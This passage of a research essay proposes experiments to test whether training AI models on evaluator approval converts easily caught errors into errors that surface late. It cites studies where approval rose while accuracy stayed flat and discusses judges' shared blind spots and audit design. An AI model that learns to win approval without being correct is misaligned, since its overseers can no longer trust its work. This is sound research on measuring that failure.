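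Dividing each trained copy's count of early errors by the untrained copy's count gives the survival fraction s_E, and the same division for late errors gives s_L. By the odds rule, the late share has risen if s_L is larger than s_E. If s_L is above 1, there has been conversion, meaning that training added more late errors than it removed.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the closest existing version of this experiment. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers, and training favoured the answers it accepted. Neither the model nor the judge saw the answer key used for the audit. Approval rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

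Rajput and colleagues simulated a different case, in which a simple classifier learned only from the errors that a checker noticed. Multiplying out the published rates gives these counts per 1,000 answers:

| | Early-caught errors | Late-surfacing errors | s_E | s_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, mathematics | 276 → 75 | 515 → 723 | 0.27 | 1.40 |
| Rajput and colleagues, simulation | 104 → 55 | 334 → 249 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

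Zhou's result shows conversion, and rewarding the judge's approval seems to have caused it. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed.

The simulation produced selective removal. Late errors fell by a quarter even though no correction targeted them, because what the classifier learned elsewhere carried over to them. Rajput and colleagues also tried this kind of training on real language models, but it made the models worse, so they couldn't observe selective removal there.

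Neither result settles the question. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from working through each problem. When the model could reason first, it started at 84% accuracy, and approval ended only about 9 points above accuracy. On a test of common misconceptions, where it started at 89%, approval didn't exceed accuracy. This fits the accuracy objection, according to which there should be little conversion on tasks the model can do.

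### Following each task

Totals can hide movement in both directions. Since every copy gets the same tasks, researchers can also compare the untrained and trained copies task by task. The worked example of conversion, which ended with 8 early errors and 30 late ones, could have come about like this:

| Result before training | Correct afterwards | Caught early afterwards | Surfaces late afterwards |
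|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (900 tasks) | 899 | 1 | 0 |
| Caught early (80 tasks) | 53 | 7 | 20 |
| Surfaces late (20 tasks) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Here training fixed half of the original late errors but hid 20 errors that reviewers used to catch.

Some tasks would change cells even without training, because a model's answers and reviewers' verdicts vary from run to run. Running the untrained copy twice shows how many of these changes to expect by chance.

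Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tracked how answers to questions changed across 814 training runs. Their models answered factual questions or said "I don't know". When graders had the right answers, between 1.5 and 2 answers in 100 went from wrong to right, and between 1.1 and 1.5 went from right to wrong. Answers also changed in both directions when models were rewarded for matching the untrained model's most common answer, so most of the change was unrelated to the information graders had.

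The test tasks must be new, because testing these runs on their training questions would have greatly exaggerated conversion. On those questions, a judge approved its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

Researchers also need to break down results by type of task. One judge rejected 11 of a model's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly. This change was not visible in its overall accuracy or refusal rate.

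### Weak and strong evaluators

An experiment could vary the evaluator as Aouad and colleagues did. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to imitate the preferences of one much larger model, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000.

A bigger evaluator isn't always much better. In Zhou's experiment, a judge 3.5 times the size of the original still accepted 77% of the trained model's wrong answers. The judge's procedure mattered more than its size. The original judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute each answer before judging it, but only about 1% when it had to write down its own answer first. Training on the verdicts of a judge that solved each problem independently kept wrong acceptances near zero. These results strongly support the evaluator objection, but this method works only if the judge can solve the problem itself.

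### What else could change the result

The share of errors detected late can rise even when nobody trains against the evaluator that does the reviewing. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, reports that a fixed judge accepted 31.1% of one kind of failure at first, and 50.0% of those that remained after a robot's control system had improved. The search for improvements hadn't used that judge. The copies trained on correct answers serve as a control for this effect. If their late share rises as much as that of the copies trained on approval, approval isn't the cause.

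The reviewers might also change as they get tired or learn what to look for, so a lower detection rate could mean either worse reviewing or different errors. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, give an extreme example of the second. They scored a checker of answer format by how well it separated successful mathematics answers from failed ones. As the model learned the format, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The checker still recognized badly formatted answers almost perfectly, but by then nearly all the failures were well-formatted answers with wrong numbers.

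Mixing the same set of old outputs into every round of review makes it possible to distinguish a change in the errors from a change in the reviewers. If reviewers keep catching the old errors at the same rate but catch fewer of the new ones, the errors have changed.

The model and the evaluator must also see the whole task, to avoid the problem Chandna and colleagues found in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.

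Finally, the audit has to be accurate as well as deep. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a study of 226,000 answers that automatic checkers had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. Suppose reviewers accept 900 sound outputs and 20 faulty ones, and the audit wrongly fails 1% of the sound ones. It will report 29 late errors instead of 20. These false alarms appear in every copy's results and pull s_L towards 1, so a second auditor should confirm each failure.

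### How large and how expensive

Late errors are rare, so measuring their rate takes many tasks. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For late rates of 2% and 3%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800 tasks per group.

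Comparing the two groups on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. If half of the late errors in the 2% group also occur in the other group, about 2,350 tasks are enough.

The share is easier to test when the effect is large. With 3,800 tasks, the example of selective removal would produce 380 errors before training and about 68 afterwards. The share of errors detected late would rise from 20% to 56% (plus or minus about 12 percentage points). An experiment could therefore confirm the share reading with far fewer tasks than it would need to settle the rate reading.

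If people spend ten minutes on each program, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewing 7,600 outputs takes almost 1,300 hours. That whole study used about 150 hours and 250 questions per task. Training also requires computing time. Each full-text run by Chandna and colleagues used about eight GPUs for three days. AI reviewers would be far cheaper, but the results would apply only to AI reviewers.

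Testing on more tasks can't make up for too few training runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3, approval diverged from accuracy in three of five runs, so a lab that trained only one copy per condition could have reported either a divergence or none.

The experiment also doesn't measure how long errors take to detect, since the audit finds every late error at once. Foresight-SWE, the benchmark by Patel and colleagues, could partly fill this gap because the dates of its defects are known. But its tests would miss new kinds of error introduced by a model.

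### Cheaper evidence

Researchers can insert known errors into finished work and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and also find 8 natural ones, the work contains an estimated 10 natural errors, 2 of which they missed.

A test that uses planted errors assumes they are as easy to find as natural ones. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) planted errors in mathematical descriptions of planning problems. An automatic checker caught 44.5% of them when it had a reference to compare against, but 29.2% when it had only the information available in real use. For missing constraints, detection dropped from 100% to zero. The average detection rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant and what the reviewers can see.

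Recchia and colleagues tried to make planted errors realistic by having models write them and experts check or rewrite them. But if the claim is right, approval training leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss, so planted errors made without that training will be too easy to find. In the example of selective removal, reviewers found 8 errors and 10 were hidden, not 2. This method is therefore biased against the claim. Planting errors that a deep audit has found in the trained model's own work would reduce the bias.

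A company can re-audit a random sample of accepted work thoroughly months later, when some of the consequences are known. If 2% of accepted items contain errors that are detected late, a sample of about 750 is enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. Random selection matters because users mostly report faults in the parts they use most. Re-auditing also reduces right-censoring, because the company doesn't have to wait for every error to surface.

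Each year's sample needs the same audit, because better tools find more old errors and would bias the comparison between years. Developers may rewrite or delete faulty parts before the audit, so the company should also save a copy of the work as delivered.

Re-audits are better for measuring late errors than for removing them. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, auditing 40% of items at random and training on the results lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most audits went to items that the ordinary checker could already judge.

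For tasks that are hard to supervise, Bowkis and colleagues propose using research projects completed after a model's training data ends, so that the data doesn't contain the answers. Agents would work on the same problems, reviewers would judge the results, and researchers would check those judgments against the known outcomes. The cutoff limits the supply of projects, but using older models would give researchers more to choose from.

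Finished projects probably overrepresent questions that somebody managed to answer, and some of the accepted answers will be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using non-experts as the ordinary reviewers on tasks that only experts can judge. That would reveal errors that non-experts miss, but not those that experts miss too.

**Two reviewers.** Suppose two people review the same work independently. One finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 40 of the first one's 60, or two thirds. If that reviewer finds two thirds of all errors, there are

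60 × 50 / 40 = 75 errors in all.

Together they found 70, so they missed about 5.

The calculation assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If the reviewers share blind spots, the estimate is too low. For example, if there are 25 more errors that neither could have noticed, the true total is 100, but the lists are the same and the estimate is still 75.

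AI reviewers often miss the same errors. In a test of AI-written programs, Zhou found that three judges from different model families or of different sizes all accepted the same 16.4% of the faulty programs, more than twice the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges are worth only about two independent votes. An estimate based on several reviewers is more trustworthy when they work in very different ways, such as a person and a program that generates random tests.

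### Records that outsiders lack

Outsiders often can't tell who wrote a given piece of code. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 merged changes attributed to AI agents in their data. Agents had written all the substantive code in 67% of them, people had contributed to another 22%, and people alone had written 6%. The rest were unclear.

AI developers can keep much better records:

- copies of a model saved at different points in training, with the amount of optimization each received
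- the evaluators' verdicts on outputs, including rejected ones that never reach the public
- the number of tasks their systems have done and, where users allow it, which session produced the work behind a later complaint.

A developer could run much of the experiment on the saved copies without training anything new. It could publish how many of each copy's errors were detected early and how many late, without releasing the models. The scale is feasible, since OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor covered more than 54,000 coding tasks.

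Settling the question requires an independent audit as well as evaluators' verdicts. In one of the real training runs by Rajput and colleagues, every measurement that relied on the checker gave an error rate near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

If the claim is about total harm, testing it requires records from actual use. Customers often know how much damage a late error did, and developers know how many tasks the AI performed, so neither can work out the total harm alone.

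### What should change people's minds

Supporters of the share reading should give it up if s_L is no higher than s_E in repeated runs, with both weak and strong evaluators and on tasks both easy and hard to supervise. Supporters of the rate reading should give it up if more optimization doesn't raise the late rate in an experiment large enough to detect a rise from 2% to 3%.

The argument from capability would be weaker if, with the same tasks and reviewers, errors caught early declined faster than errors caught late as models got larger. There is already some evidence of this. Rajput and colleagues found that one checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. Flaws in the answer key could explain part of the increase, because as a model makes fewer real mistakes, correct answers wrongly marked as mistakes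 make up a larger share of its apparent errors.

If training removed most early errors and left s_L near 1, that would seriously weaken the shared-causes objection. The better-evaluators objection would fail if training on a strong evaluator left as many late errors as training on a weak one. A rising late rate on tasks that the model can do and the evaluator can judge would seriously weaken the accuracy objection. Zhou's main experiment doesn't provide this evidence, because the model got four out of five answers wrong before training began.
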